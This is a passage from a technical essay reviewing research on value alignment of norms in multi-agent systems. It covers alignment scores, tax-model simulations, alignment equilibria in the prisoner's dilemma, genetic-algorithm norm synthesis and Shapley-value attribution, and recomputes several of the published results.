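This makes it puzzling that Sierra and colleagues report a three-way tie under every formula when both agents choose at random. They explain that random play leads to an egalitarian society, which none of the norms makes more unequal. Random play does treat α and β alike on average, but one of them usually comes out ahead in any particular game, and strict equality counts the gap whoever is ahead. Starting from (0, 0), the average final gap is about 0.28 without tax and 0.23 under the incremental tax. That is a relative alignment of over 0.004, more than the margin by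 which the incremental tax wins when α always cooperates.

The flat tax provides another check. All four formulas depend only on ratios between totals, so multiplying every total by the same number does not change the score. Starting from (0, 0), a flat tax of one third multiplies every total by two thirds, so it should tie with no tax under every formula, however the agents play. Most of the paper's rankings agree, but two of the rankings for own gain put the flat tax below no tax. When α always cooperates, the order is no tax, flat tax, incremental tax. When β always defects, no tax and the incremental tax tie for first, ahead of the flat tax.

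The agents' starting balance, which the paper does not state, could explain both rankings. If the agents begin with some points, a tax reduces what they win but not what they already have, so α's gains become proportionally smaller. When α always cooperates, for example, it wins either nothing or a fixed amount, which is 6 points without tax, 4 under the flat tax and 3 under the incremental tax. But a positive starting balance would also produce this order under own gain when β always cooperates, where the paper reports a tie. Random error is another possible explanation, because the paper does not specify how small a difference counts as a tie.

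The main result for strict equality still holds. From any equal start, the gap under the incremental tax is no larger than the gap with no tax.

### How much should each path and each moment count?

Sierra and colleagues assume that all transitions are equally likely. They admit this is unrealistic, because norms make some states easier to reach than others and agents rarely choose evenly between their options. They suggest giving less weight to unlikely paths when the probabilities are known.

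The assumption also fits poorly with their view that norms work through incentives. Suppose the platform introduces a fine large enough to deter any agent that cares about points. An agent that chooses at random will defect in half the rounds both before and after. The calculation then includes the fines the agent pays but leaves out deterrence, which is the reason for having the fine. The 2022 formula can include deterrence, because the probabilities of the paths may reflect how agents respond. In the tax model, however, the evaders do not respond, because Montes and Sierra have them attempt to evade every time.

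An example in *Measuring Value Alignment*, by Fazl Barez and Philip Torr, shows how much the weights can matter. A self-driving car is safe, unsafe or in an accident. Driving fast takes it from safe to unsafe with probability 0.8, a transition that scores −0.2 for safety, and from unsafe to an accident with probability 0.6, a transition that scores −0.4. The example does not define what happens the rest of the time. If the car otherwise stays in its current state, driving fast twice gives four possible paths.

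| Path | Probability | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Safe → unsafe → accident | 0.48 | −0.30 |
| Safe → unsafe → unsafe | 0.32 | −0.10 |
| Safe → safe → unsafe | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| Safe → safe → safe | 0.04 | 0 |

Counting the paths equally gives a score of −0.125. Weighting them by probability gives −0.19, because the worst path is also the most likely. Barez and Torr count paths equally and report a score of around −0.22, from four paths that they do not list.

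They compare this with a rule that the car must always drive slowly, which they score at 0 because the car stays safe. But by their figures, driving slowly keeps the car safe with a probability of only 0.9. If the car became unsafe the rest of the time, the first step alone would have an expected score of −0.02. The slow rule would still be much better than the other one.

The 2019 formula also gives every moment on a path the same weight. Montes and Sierra point out that other fields often discount transitions in the distant future. Sierra and colleagues suggest that someone might instead want to give the distant future more weight, because it could be more important. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step counts nine tenths as much as the one before, so the tenth has a weight of 0.39. The score of the uHelp rule that makes children safe only in the tenth week would then drop from −0.80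 to −0.88. Giving later weeks more weight would raise the score. The 2022 formula is the extreme case, because it gives all the weight to the last state.

Discounting also prevents the cancellation that makes the two formulas agree. An improvement in the first round counts more than the same improvement in the tenth, so two norms with the same start and end states can get different scores.

An average hides fluctuations too. Three steps that score 0.2 each have the same average as three that score 0.6, −0.6 and 0.6. Sierra and colleagues note that some people may prefer steady improvement, and they suggest taking the variance into account, but they leave this for future work, as Montes and Sierra do with discounting. A designer could subtract a penalty for variance, but would have to decide how much improvement to give up for a given amount of stability.

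### Averaging path by path

Barez and Torr also take their averages in a different order. They first find the average preference along each path, and then average the results over the paths:

D = (1/|Π|) Σ_π (1/|π|) Σᵢ R(πᵢ, πᵢ₊₁)

Π is the set of paths the norm allows, |π| is the length of a path π, and R is the preference function.

Suppose a norm allows two paths. One has a single transition, which scores 1, and the other has three transitions, which each score 0. Barez and Torr's formula gives (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. The formula from 2019 adds up the same preferences but divides by the total number of transitions, which gives 1/4. The two formulas give the same result when all the paths have the same length, as they do in the sampled version.

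When paths differ in length, whether to average path by path or over all transitions depends on what the designer wants to know. Suppose a path is one family's time on uHelp and a transition is one school pick-up. Averaging path by path measures how well a rule serves the average family, and a family that leaves after one bad pick-up counts as much as one that stays for years. Averaging over all transitions measures how well the average pick-up goes. This could make the rule look better than it is, because the families it serves badly would leave early and contribute few pick-ups.

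### Did the norm cause the improvement?

A norm can have a high degree of alignment without making anything better. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation average +1 under the 2020 Gini formula. If α and β would have cooperated anyway, a ban on defection would also score +1, but its relative alignment compared with no norm would be 0.

Negative scores can mislead as well. Under strict equality, every norm that leads from an equal start to an unequal outcome gets a negative score, including the incremental tax. By the 2019 definition, the tax is therefore misaligned with equality, even though it leaves less inequality than having no tax.

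The 2022 tax model shows how much a normative system's score can differ from its improvement over a baseline. The 200 agents start with random wealth between 0 and 100. The best normative system Montes and Sierra found for equality scores 0.95 after ten transitions. A baseline that collects no taxes and catches no evaders, so that nobody's wealth changes, scores 0.34. This is expected, because wealth spread evenly between 0 and 100 has a Gini index of about 1/3, and 1 − 2 × 1/3 is about 0.33. The norms therefore account for only 0.61 of the 0.95. The best system for fairness, meaning that evaders should end up poor, scores slightly lower at 0.93, but its baseline scores −0.59, so the norms raised the score by 1.52.

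These improvements depend on the choice of baseline. With wealth frozen, the comparison measures how much the society has changed since the start. But Montes and Sierra let unregulated agents exchange money freely, which could increase or decrease equality without any norms. If free exchange would have raised the equality score from 0.34 to 0.60, the norms' effect would be 0.35, whereas if it would have lowered the score to 0.10, their effect would be 0.85. To find out what a norm causes, a designer has to simulate the same agents from the same start with and without it. That requires a model of how the agents would choose their actions in each case, including how they would respond to each other.

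## What happens when agents choose their own strategies?

Most norms leave agents some freedom, and a norm's score depends on how they use that freedom. Suppose the platform detects every defection by α and β and fines the defector 4 points. If both agents choose at random between cooperating and defecting, the fine lowers their average from 4.5 points a round to 2.5, so it looks bad for personal gain. If both agents instead maximise their points, the fine is good for personal gain, because they cooperate and earn 6 points each, whereas without it they would defect and earn 3.

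Montes and Sierra (2020) separate the agents' strategies from the designer's norms because different parties control them. To predict how well a norm will score, the designer therefore needs to know which strategies the agents will settle on.

### Alignment equilibrium

Game theory's usual answer is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which no agent can gain by changing only its own action. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, because defecting earns an agent 3 points more than cooperating whatever the other agent does.

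An alignment equilibrium applies the same test to alignment scores. Let eᵢ be the strategy of agent i. The strategies e*₁, …, e*ₙ are in alignment equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative strategy eᵢ,

Algnᵢ(e*₁, …, e*ᵢ, …, e*ₙ) ≥ Algnᵢ(e*₁, …, eᵢ, …, e*ₙ)

The norms stay fixed, and each agent's score uses the value that agent cares about, so one agent may pursue equality while the other pursues personal gain. If the game lasts one round and the preferences are the points, the definition reduces to the Nash equilibrium of that round.

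An alignment equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are alignment scores. Montes and Sierra present it as a generalisation because it covers repeated play and any value that has a formula, but standard game theory already covers repeated games, and its payoffs can represent anything the players care about. Montes, Osman and Sierra (2022) in effect accept this in *A computational model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development framework*, where they let a game's utilities represent values other than money and see no need for new solution concepts.

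This view also helps show when an alignment equilibrium exists, a question the 2020 paper left open. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. In ten rounds with two actions each, an agent has a huge but finite number of complete plans. If we treat the expected alignment of each pair of plans as a payoff, Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in which agents may randomise over plans. The guarantee no longer applies if the agents are limited to a few kinds of strategy, as in Montes and Sierra's experiment. Existence is easier to show when all the agents have the same score, as they do with equality under the Gini-based formula. If some combination of strategies gives the highest possible score, it is an equilibrium, because no agent can raise the score further.

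*Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes a similarly named but different equilibrium, in which a system's norms and its members' values align with each other. This equilibrium can end when members join or leave, or when their values change. An alignment equilibrium takes the values and norms as given and concerns only the strategies.

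### Pareto optimal alignment

An equilibrium may be bad for every agent in it, so Montes and Sierra also adapt the classical idea of Pareto optimality. A combination of strategies gives a Pareto optimal alignment if no other combination would raise one agent's alignment without lowering another's. As with the equilibrium, the comparison is between whole strategies, and each agent may have its own value.

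The two tests are independent. Under personal gain, mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal but not an equilibrium, and mutual defection is an equilibrium but not Pareto optimal.

Some researchers put the moral principle into the solution concept instead of the agents' scores. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2021) defines a Rawlsian equilibrium, which maximises the worst-off player's expected payoff among Pareto optimal outcomes, and a Bentham-Harsányi equilibrium, which maximises the sum of the payoffs. In this prisoner's dilemma, both select mutual cooperation. A designer can aim for that outcome, but its selection doesn't mean that agents who want points will keep cooperating.

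### When both agents have fixed cooperation rates

Montes and Sierra looked for both kinds of outcome in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with no norms imposed and 10,000 sampled games for each pair of strategies. They could not search every possible strategy, so they tried two families. In the first, each agent cooperates with a fixed probability in every round, whatever has happened before. Call α's probability p and β's q. They reported these equilibria:

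| α's value | β's value | Reported equilibrium | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equality | Any p = q | Only if both are 0 or both are 1 |
| Personal gain | Personal gain | p = q = 0 | No |
| Personal gain | Equality | p = q = 0 | No |

The results for personal gain follow from a short calculation. The four possible rewards, 0, 3, 6 and 9, score −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. Multiplying each score by its probability gives α's expected alignment:

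pq × 1/3 + p(1 − q) × (−1) + (1 − p)q × 1 + (1 − p)(1 − q) × (−1/3) = −1/3 − (2/3)p + (4/3)q

Every round has the same expected score, so the formula holds for ten rounds as well as for one. The terms containing pq cancel, so cooperating lowers an agent's score by the same amount whatever the other agent does. Raising p always lowers α's score, so α should never cooperate, and by symmetry neither should β. Both then score −1/3, whereas both would score 1/3 if they always cooperated. An agent that switches from never cooperating to always cooperating lowers its own score by 2/3 and raises the other's by 4/3, but its own score does not include the other's gain.

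When α cares about personal gain and β about equality, α still defects whatever β does. β can then keep the totals equal only by defecting too. Mutual defection gives β a perfect equality score of 1 and α a score of −1/3. Mutual cooperation would leave β's score at 1 and raise α's to 1/3, so the equilibrium isn't Pareto optimal. β is indifferent between the two outcomes because its formula ignores how much the two agents have.

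### Is every pair of equal rates an equilibrium?

Montes and Sierra argue that if β's cooperation rate is fixed, α's equality score is highest when α has the same rate. Every pair with p = q would then be an equilibrium, so there would be infinitely many. They read this result off a plot of 10 by 10 pairs of rates for the ten-round game and did not derive it algebraically. The following calculations, which are not in their paper, contradict it.

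In a single round from (0, 0), the equality score is 1 if the agents choose the same action and −1 if they choose different ones. α should therefore make a match as likely as possible. If β cooperates with probability 0.7, the chance of a match is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This is highest at p = 1, where it is 0.70, compared with 0.58 at p = 0.7. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the best strategy is to guess heads every time. If β's rate is below 0.5, α should never cooperate.

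A single round therefore has three equilibria for equality: both agents always cooperate, both always defect, or both cooperate with probability 0.5. In the third, α has a 50 per cent chance of matching β whatever it does, so it cannot raise its expected score by changing its probability of cooperating. The expected score there is 0, although both agents care only about equality and a score of 1 is possible.

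Ten rounds are more complicated because the score depends on running totals. α now has two ways to keep them close. It can match β as often as possible within each round, which favours p = 1, or it can earn points at the same average speed as β over the whole game, which favours p = 0.7. The best rate is a compromise:

| α's cooperation rate | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approximate equality score when q = 0.7** | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

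So p = q = 0.7 is not an equilibrium over ten rounds either, since α can do slightly better at 0.8. The difference is less than 0.02, which would be hard to see on a plot. In very long games, chance differences between the totals become small relative to the totals, and α's best rate approaches β's. The reported result describes that limit reasonably well, but it is not exact for the game in the experiment.

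The mistake does not affect the two Pareto optimal equilibria. If β always cooperates or always defects, α can keep the totals equal only by doing the same.

### When one agent reacts to the other

In the second family of strategies, β still cooperates at a fixed rate, but α responds to the previous round. α chooses at random in the first round and then follows one of three rules:

- **Tit-for-tat:** copy β's last action.
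- **Mostly cooperate:** defect only if both agents defected in the last round.
- **Mostly defect:** cooperate only if both agents cooperated in the last round.

Montes and Sierra reported an equilibrium for each combination of values:

| α's value | β's value | α's strategy | β's strategy | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equality | Tit-for-tat or mostly cooperate | Always cooperate | Yes |
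| Personal gain | Personal gain | Tit-for-tat or mostly defect | Always defect | No |
| Personal gain | Equality | Tit-for-tat or mostly defect | Always defect | No |
| Equality | Personal gain | Tit-for-tat or mostly cooperate | Always cooperate | Yes |

They concluded that the outcome depends on the value held by α, the agent that reacts. Both agents end up cooperating if α wants equality and defecting if α wants personal gain. They also concluded that giving α these strategies had moved the equilibrium for equality towards cooperation, so that mutual cooperation was the only equilibrium left.

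However, several entries do not satisfy the definition. In one, both agents want personal gain, α plays tit-for-tat and β always defects. Against tit-for-tat, β's expected total over ten rounds is 33 + 24q, where q is its cooperation rate, so it can raise its total from 33 to 57 by always cooperating. Montes and Sierra note that β's gain rises with its cooperation rate here. If β never cooperates, α does equally well with tit-for-tat and mostly defect, but only the second gives β a reason to keep defecting. Against mostly defect, β expects 33 points if it never cooperates, 30 if it always does, and less than 33 at any rate in between.

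The last row has a similar problem. Against an α that mostly cooperates, β earns 57 points on average by always cooperating but about 71 by cooperating 30 per cent of the time. A β that wants personal gain would therefore cooperate less often, and only an α that plays tit-for-tat would keep it cooperating.

The table also leaves out an equilibrium in which both agents want equality, α mostly defects and β always defects. After the random first round they make the same choice every time, and their equality score averages about 0.65. α cannot raise it, since tit-for-tat would produce the same play and mostly cooperate would score 0. β cannot raise it either, because α would usually answer cooperation with defection. But if α played tit-for-tat and β always cooperated, the score would be about 0.74. The first round can leave the agents 9 points apart in both cases, but the gap lowers the score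 less when they cooperate because their totals grow faster.

Two agents that both value equality can therefore settle on strategies that serve equality less well than others would. This equilibrium is fragile, because α could switch to tit-for-tat without any loss, and β would then benefit from cooperating. It is still an equilibrium because neither agent can do better by changing its strategy alone. The same pair of strategies is also an equilibrium for the other three combinations of values. α's value still matters, because an equilibrium in which β always cooperates exists only if α values equality.

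That cooperation also depends on the restriction to fixed rates. A β that wants points and faces tit-for-tat could raise its expected total from 57 to 60 by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, when α can no longer retaliate. An equilibrium in a restricted set of strategies may disappear when an agent can use a strategy outside that set.

### Can a norm move the equilibrium?

The 2020 experiment had no norms to compare, and Montes and Sierra left the effect of taxes, fines and bans on the equilibria to future work. In 2022 Montes and colleagues tested two rule changes in a three-round version of the game with the same payoffs. They used backward induction, which finds the equilibrium of the last round first and works back to the beginning. This rules out equilibria that depend on threats an agent would not carry out.

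With the default rules, both agents always defect and finish with 9 points each. The first rule change makes defection unavailable to an agent that has just defected twice in a row. Montes and colleagues found that this produces some cooperation and that both agents earn more points.

The size of the improvement is easy to work out. Each time an agent cooperates, it loses 3 points and the other gains 6. If α cooperates a times in three rounds and β cooperates b times, α's total is

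9 − 3a + 6b

The ban forces each agent to cooperate at least once, and neither wants to cooperate more than that. With a = b = 1, both finish with 12 points, and their average personal-gain score rises from −1/3 to −1/9. If they always cooperated, each would finish with 18 points and their average score would be 1/3.

Agents may become less equal partway through a game even if they finish with equal totals. If both defect in the first round, only α cooperates in the second and only β cooperates in the third, their totals go from (3, 3) to (3, 12) to (12, 12). The Gini formula scores these states 1, −0.2 and 1, for an average of 0.6, whereas constant defection scores 1 throughout. If only the final state counts, both sequences score 1.

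The second change removes the ban and alters what happens when both agents defect. Instead of both earning 3 points, one agent, chosen by a coin toss, gets 9 and the other gets nothing. Montes and colleagues compare this to two countries that both keep polluting, after which extreme weather damages one country's economy and gives the other an advantage. The agents go back to defecting in every round. Each now expects 13.5 points, more than under the ban, but there is a one in four chance that one of them finishes with all 27. The expected equality score of the final state falls from 1 to 0. A rule can therefore change how well a system serves a value even when the agents' strategies stay the same.

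How much intervention is needed depends on why the agents are stuck. Two agents that want equality have no conflict of interest, because any change in the totals affects both their scores equally. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) calls a game a pure coordination problem if it has several Pareto optimal equilibria and the agents have identical interests over them. With fixed cooperation rates, constant mutual cooperation and constant mutual defection are two such equilibria. The platform could recommend cooperation, and neither agent would have a reason to deviate once it expected the other to comply. Agents that want personal gain would ignore such a recommendation, so the platform would have to change the payoffs or remove an action.

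An open platform may also need more than stability against one agent's change of strategy, because new kinds of agent can arrive and successful ones can multiply. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) uses a stricter test, called evolutionarily stable alignment. A population of agents passes if humans receive some of its output and the population returns to its original mix after a small number of agents of any other type enter. A population of agents that always share with humans and will trade with anyone fails this test.

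In a 2023 doctoral thesis, also titled *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes describes a general procedure for using such predictions. The designer predicts the most likely outcomes under a set of rules, for instance with the Nash equilibrium, and evaluates them by the community's values. If the evaluation is unsatisfactory, the designer adds new rules and repeats the process. Predicting the outcomes of long games takes a lot of computation because the number of possible histories grows exponentially, from 64 in three rounds to over a million in ten.

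When norms allow several equilibria, their degree of alignment can depend on which one the agents reach. In the game with a reacting α, alignment with equality could be 0.65 or 0.74 under the same rules. A cautious designer could rank norms by their worst equilibrium, while one who can recommend a strategy to the agents, and expects them to follow it, could rank norms by their best.

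## How are the norms that best serve a value found?

A designer who has three tax rules to choose from can score each of them and pick the best, as Sierra and colleagues did in 2019. But most rules contain numbers that somebody has to set, such as a tax rate or the size of a fine, and there are far too many combinations to score them all. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, treat the choice as an optimisation problem:

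N* = arg max Algn(N, v), over all N in 𝒩

𝒩 is a family of normative systems whose norms differ only in the numbers filled in. Algn(N, v) measures how well the system N aligns with the value v, and "arg max" picks the system with the highest alignment. In the most similar work, Serramià and colleagues instead choose the best subset from a list of finished norms.

The method has four steps. First, the designer chooses the variables that describe a state. Second, the designer writes the norms and specifies which of their parameters can vary, and within what limits. A parking rule might have a fine as its parameter, and a rule about television might have a yes-or-no parameter for whether the viewer is under age. Third, the designer writes a semantics function that scores states against the value. Fourth, the designer runs a search for the parameter settings that best align the norms with the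 value.

The search covers only the family of norms defined in the second step. If a minimum income were the best way to promote equality, but the designer had written only tax norms, the search could not find it.

### The tax society

Montes and Sierra demonstrate the method on the tax model from the earlier sections, which has 200 agents in five wealth groups that are redrawn at every step. The agents pay tax into a common fund, which grows by 5 per cent and is then returned to them in full. Ten of the agents are evaders, who still receive their share of the fund, and the other 190 always pay.

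Four norms govern each step:

| Norm | What it sets | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|
| **Collection** | The share of its wealth that an agent in each group pays | 0 to 100% for each group |
| **Redistribution** | The share of the fund that each group receives and splits equally among its members | 0 to 100% for each group, adding up to 100% |
| **Detection** | The chance of catching an evader at each step | 0 to 50% |
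| **Fine** | The surcharge a caught evader pays on top of the evaded tax | 0 to 100% |

An evader never pays more than it has. The limit on detection represents the difficulties real tax authorities face, though Montes and Sierra stress that this is a toy model, not a guide to tax policy. Because no agent chooses a strategy, the designer doesn't have to predict an equilibrium.

The allowed ranges have a consequence that the papers do not mention. If the surcharge is a percentage of the evaded tax, which is the natural reading of their description, an evader pays on average

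detection × (1 + fine)

times as much as an honest agent with the same wealth. Even at the upper limits this is only 0.5 × 2 = 1. So no system in the family can make evasion more expensive, on average, than paying.

The baselines given earlier, for a society in which nothing happens, are 0.34 for equality and −0.59 for fairness (evaders ending up in the poorest group). The equality baseline comes from a Gini index of about 1/3. Two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 100 differ by 33.3 on average, and the average wealth is 50, so the index is 33.3/(2 × 50). This would give an equality score of 0.33, but the Gini formula also compares each of the 200 agents with itself, and these zero differences lower the index enough to raise the score to 0.34.

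### Searching with a genetic algorithm

The four norms have twelve parameters, eleven of which are free because the redistribution shares must add up to 100 per cent. Trying every combination is impractical, since even ten settings for each free parameter would mean scoring 100 billion systems. Methods that follow the slope of a function uphill are also unsuitable, because the alignment score comes from simulations and has no formula to differentiate.

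Montes and Sierra therefore use a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selecting and combining the better ones. They start with 100 normative systems with random parameters. To score each one, they simulate 500 paths of ten steps and average the scores of the final states. They then select two parents, each time drawing two candidates at random and keeping the better one.

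The search blends the parents' parameters to make new candidates, whose values may fall slightly outside the parents' range. With the setting used here, parents that catch 30 and 40 per cent of evaders could produce a candidate that catches anything from 27.5 to 42.5 per cent. This lets the search explore without the random mutations that many genetic algorithms need. The five best members of the old population replace the five worst new ones, so the search doesn't lose good systems.

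The search ends after 500 rounds, after 50 rounds without a better candidate, or as soon as a candidate scores above 0.9. These are the systems it found:

| | Optimised for equality | Optimised for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| **Collection, poorest group to richest** | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27% | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66% |
| **Redistribution, poorest group to richest** | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13% | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9% |
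| **Detection** | 44% | 45% |
| **Fine** | 61% | 56% |
| **Degree of alignment** | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Montes and Sierra call these systems optimal, but both score above the 0.9 threshold, so the search would have stopped as soon as it found them. Nothing shows that they are the best in the family, and details such as the fourth group's tax rate under the equality system may not mean much.

Very different systems can also pass. Suppose the authority took everyone's entire wealth at every step, returned it in equal shares and caught half of the evaders each time. The 190 honest agents would all have the same amount, and only evaders who had recently avoided being caught would have more. By a rough calculation, this system would score about 0.91 for equality. Complete confiscation has no drawback in the model because the agents do not change their behaviour in response to it.

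### How the two systems work

The table shows what one step does to an honest agent with the average wealth of its group. For simplicity, it assumes that everyone pays and that agents stay in the same group until the fund has been shared out.

| Group | Wealth at the start | After one step, equality system | After one step, fairness system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poorest** | 10 | 23 | 13 |
| **Second** | 30 | 38 | 54 |
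| **Middle** | 50 | 51 | 92 |
| **Fourth** | 70 | 65 | 54 |
| **Richest** | 90 | 76 | 44 |

The equality system moves everyone's wealth towards the middle. Montes and Sierra point out that it must not move too much money, or the rich and the poor would swap places.

The fairness system does reshuffle the groups. The middle group becomes the richest, while an honest agent that started with 90 loses half its wealth. The reason for this upheaval becomes clearer from what happens to an evader in the richest group, who also starts with 90:

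| | Equality system | Fairness system |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest agent** | 76 | 44 |
| **Evader, not caught** | 100 | 103 |
| **Evader, caught** | 61 | 13 |

Under both systems, evaders pay on average only about 70 per cent as much as honest agents. But under the fairness system, the tax rate in the richest group is so high that an evader caught there owes 103 per cent of its wealth, including the surcharge, and loses everything. It then falls into the poorest group, which receives only 2 per cent of the fund, and has little chance to recover before the simulation ends. An evader has a 99.7 per cent chance of being caught at least once in ten steps.

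Montes and Sierra explain the high rates differently, suggesting that the system takes resources from the upper groups, which undetected evaders have climbed into, and redirects them to the middle, where most agents are honest. But an undetected evader pays nothing, whatever the rate. High rates hurt evaders only by increasing the penalty when they are caught.

### What the scores left out

Under the equality system, most of the evaders became the richest agents in the society. This hardly affects the equality score, because there are so few of them. If the 190 honest agents had 50 each and the ten evaders had 75 each, the score would still be 0.95.

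The fairness system put nearly all the evaders in the poorest group, but it also impoverished many law-abiding agents, most of whom ended up in the lower half of the wealth range. The poorest group always has 40 members, so at least 30 must be honest, and the same 2 per cent share keeps both them and the evaders poor. The fairness score doesn't change however badly the honest agents do.

In the 2021 paper, Montes and Sierra describe their semantics functions as proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the values. They admit that a system in which evaders end up much richer than the average honest agent goes against their sense of a fair tax code. The fairness formula doesn't explicitly capture this because it depends only on how many evaders are in the poorest group, so an evader in the second group counts the same as one who is richer than everybody else.

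I think this problem is worse when a search finds the norms than when people write them. A person who drafts three tax codes will probably leave out any that ruin honest taxpayers, so a crude measure may be good enough to rank the three. A search over eleven free parameters selects only by the formula, so it will favor any code that scores well, even one that ruins honest taxpayers.

However, these failures were visible because Montes and Sierra plotted the final wealth of evaders and honest agents separately. A designer who sees such a plot can revise the formula and search again, for example by subtracting a penalty whenever an honest agent loses half its wealth. One can also optimise for equality and fairness together, which requires a rule for combining them, but neither remedy helps with a harm that nobody thinks to plot.

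### How much does each norm contribute?

A designer may also want to know which norms are responsible for a high score. Removing one norm at a time to measure its contribution can be misleading. Suppose detection and fines together raise a score from −0.6 to 0.9, but neither changes it alone. Removing either one lowers the score by the whole 1.5, so the two losses add up to 3, twice the actual improvement.

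Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory and divides a group's winnings among its members. In this context the members are norms. Imagine adding the norms one by one, in every possible order, and recording how much the score changes when norm i joins. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes:

φᵢ = (1/|N|!) Σ_π [Algn(B_π ∪ {i}) − Algn(B_π)]

Here |N| is the number of norms, π is an order, and B_π is the set of norms that come before i in that order. In the example, whichever norm comes second adds 1.5, and each norm comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 0.75.

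To calculate this, one has to say what it means for a norm to be absent. Montes and Sierra set its parameters to their values in the baseline where nothing changes, which has no taxes, detection or fines and gives each group a fifth of the fund. The Shapley values then add up to the improvement over the baseline:

| Norm | Equality system | Fairness system |
|---|---|---|
| **Collection** | 0.50 | 0.19 |
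| **Redistribution** | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| **Detection** | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| **Fine** | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| **Total** | 0.61 | 1.52 |

Most of the fall in inequality must come from redistributing the taxes, although Montes and Sierra attribute it mainly to collecting them and hardly at all to redistribution. If everyone pays roughly the same percentage, collection hardly changes their relative wealth or the Gini index. Calculated from the group averages in the one-step example, the index is 0.32 at the start, 0.31 after collection and 0.21 after redistribution.

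Redistribution has a value of only 0.03 because of the baseline used. When it is "removed", the authority still gives the money back, but in equal shares to every group, which is close to what the equality system does anyway. The value therefore measures the benefit of departing slightly from equal shares.

A different baseline would divide the credit differently. With no taxes or fines the fund is empty, so any redistribution rule leaves the society unchanged, even one that gives the whole fund to the richest group. If the designer chose that rule for the baseline, collection without the redistribution norm would increase inequality, and redistribution would get much more of the credit. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that they have no systematic method for finding a baseline, and more than one baseline meets their requirement that nothing should change.

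Redistribution, detection and the fine get similar credit for fairness, which makes sense if the system depends on all three. Evaders can be fined only if they are detected. Without the fine, a caught evader would pay only what an honest agent pays, and without the skewed redistribution, it could recover from the fine.

Collection has a lower Shapley value, only 0.19, although without it there would be no tax to evade and nothing for the surcharge to increase. When collection is the last norm to join, it adds the entire 1.52. This happens in a quarter of the orders, which contributes 0.38 to the average. Adding collection earlier must therefore reduce the score, by about 0.25 on average. Taxes without effective enforcement make honest agents poorer relative to evaders.

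A norm can therefore have a Shapley value of zero and still be essential. In the system that Montes and Sierra optimised for both values together, collection has a Shapley value of 0.00, but without it nobody would pay anything and the combined score would drop from 0.66 to its baseline of −0.22. They warn that a Shapley value of zero means a norm is irrelevant only if the system is monotone, so that adding a norm never lowers the score. Of the systems they tested, only the one for equality is monotone.

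This also rules out starting from the baseline and tuning one norm at a time. That would take much less computation than tuning all the norms together, but the first step of introducing taxes would appear to make fairness worse.

### The cost of searching

Each round of the genetic search simulates 50,000 paths of 10 steps each. If the search runs for the maximum of 500 rounds, it simulates 250 million steps, each of which updates 200 agents. This is manageable for a simple model whose agents don't deliberate. If each agent were a large language model that had to read the rules and decide what to do, even one round would require 100 million decisions.

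The search space also grows quickly as the designer adds parameters. Montes and Sierra warned in 2021 that even a fairly small number of norms could make the search require too much computation, and in 2022 they left the study of how the computation needed grows to future work. Shapley values also become harder to compute as norms are added, because each extra norm doubles the number of combinations to score. Four norms have 16 combinations, and 20 have more than a million.

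In her 2023 thesis, Montes says that having to rerun the whole search whenever a norm is added is a major limitation. The Action Situation Language, which she developed with Osman and Sierra, is meant to make such changes easier. A designer writes rules as "if a condition holds, then a consequence follows" and gives each one a priority. When two rules conflict, the one with the higher priority applies, so the designer can add an exception without rewriting the rest. A program turns the rules into a game and predicts its outcomes, as in the three-round prisoner's dilemma described earlier. The designer still has to think of each new rule, but the language makes it easier to express and test.

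Both approaches design the norms before the system starts running, but on an open platform the mix of agents may change later. The thesis describes an alternative called IRON, which Morales and colleagues presented in 2013. IRON monitors a running system and, when a conflict occurs, creates a restriction that would have prevented it, then merges similar restrictions to keep the set small. This avoids having to predict who will join. But because some harm has to happen before the norm exists, IRON would be a poor way to learn who should be allowed to collect a child from school.

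### Norms with guarantees

An alignment score is an average over simulated paths, so even a high score doesn't rule out a disastrous path. Research on social laws, an older term for norms that restrict agents' actions, often aims for guarantees instead. Its early problems involved robots moving around a grid. A good social law prevents collisions but still lets every robot reach its destination.

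Nir and colleagues search for such laws automatically in *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* (2020). Like Montes and Sierra, they search through a space of possible rules, but they test each candidate with a verification procedure instead of a sample of simulations. A law passes only if it stops the agents from interfering with each other and still lets them achieve their goals. When a law fails, information from the verifier helps guide the search.

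Other researchers write the goal in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a formal language for stating what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) extends ATL with operations that grant actions to agents or take them away. In the paper's example, two robots must carry an oxygen tank from a salon to a patient, Bob. The salon, Bob's room and a warm balcony form a circle, and the tank moves only if both robots go in the same direction. One robot can move left or right, but the other can only move left, so they must cross the balcony, where heat could affect the tank.

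The designer can solve this by letting the second robot move right and forbidding the first to move left until the tank has reached Bob. The robots can then go straight to his room. Checking a formula in the logic confirms that, whatever they do, they cannot take the tank onto the balcony first, whereas sampling any number of paths would give less certainty.

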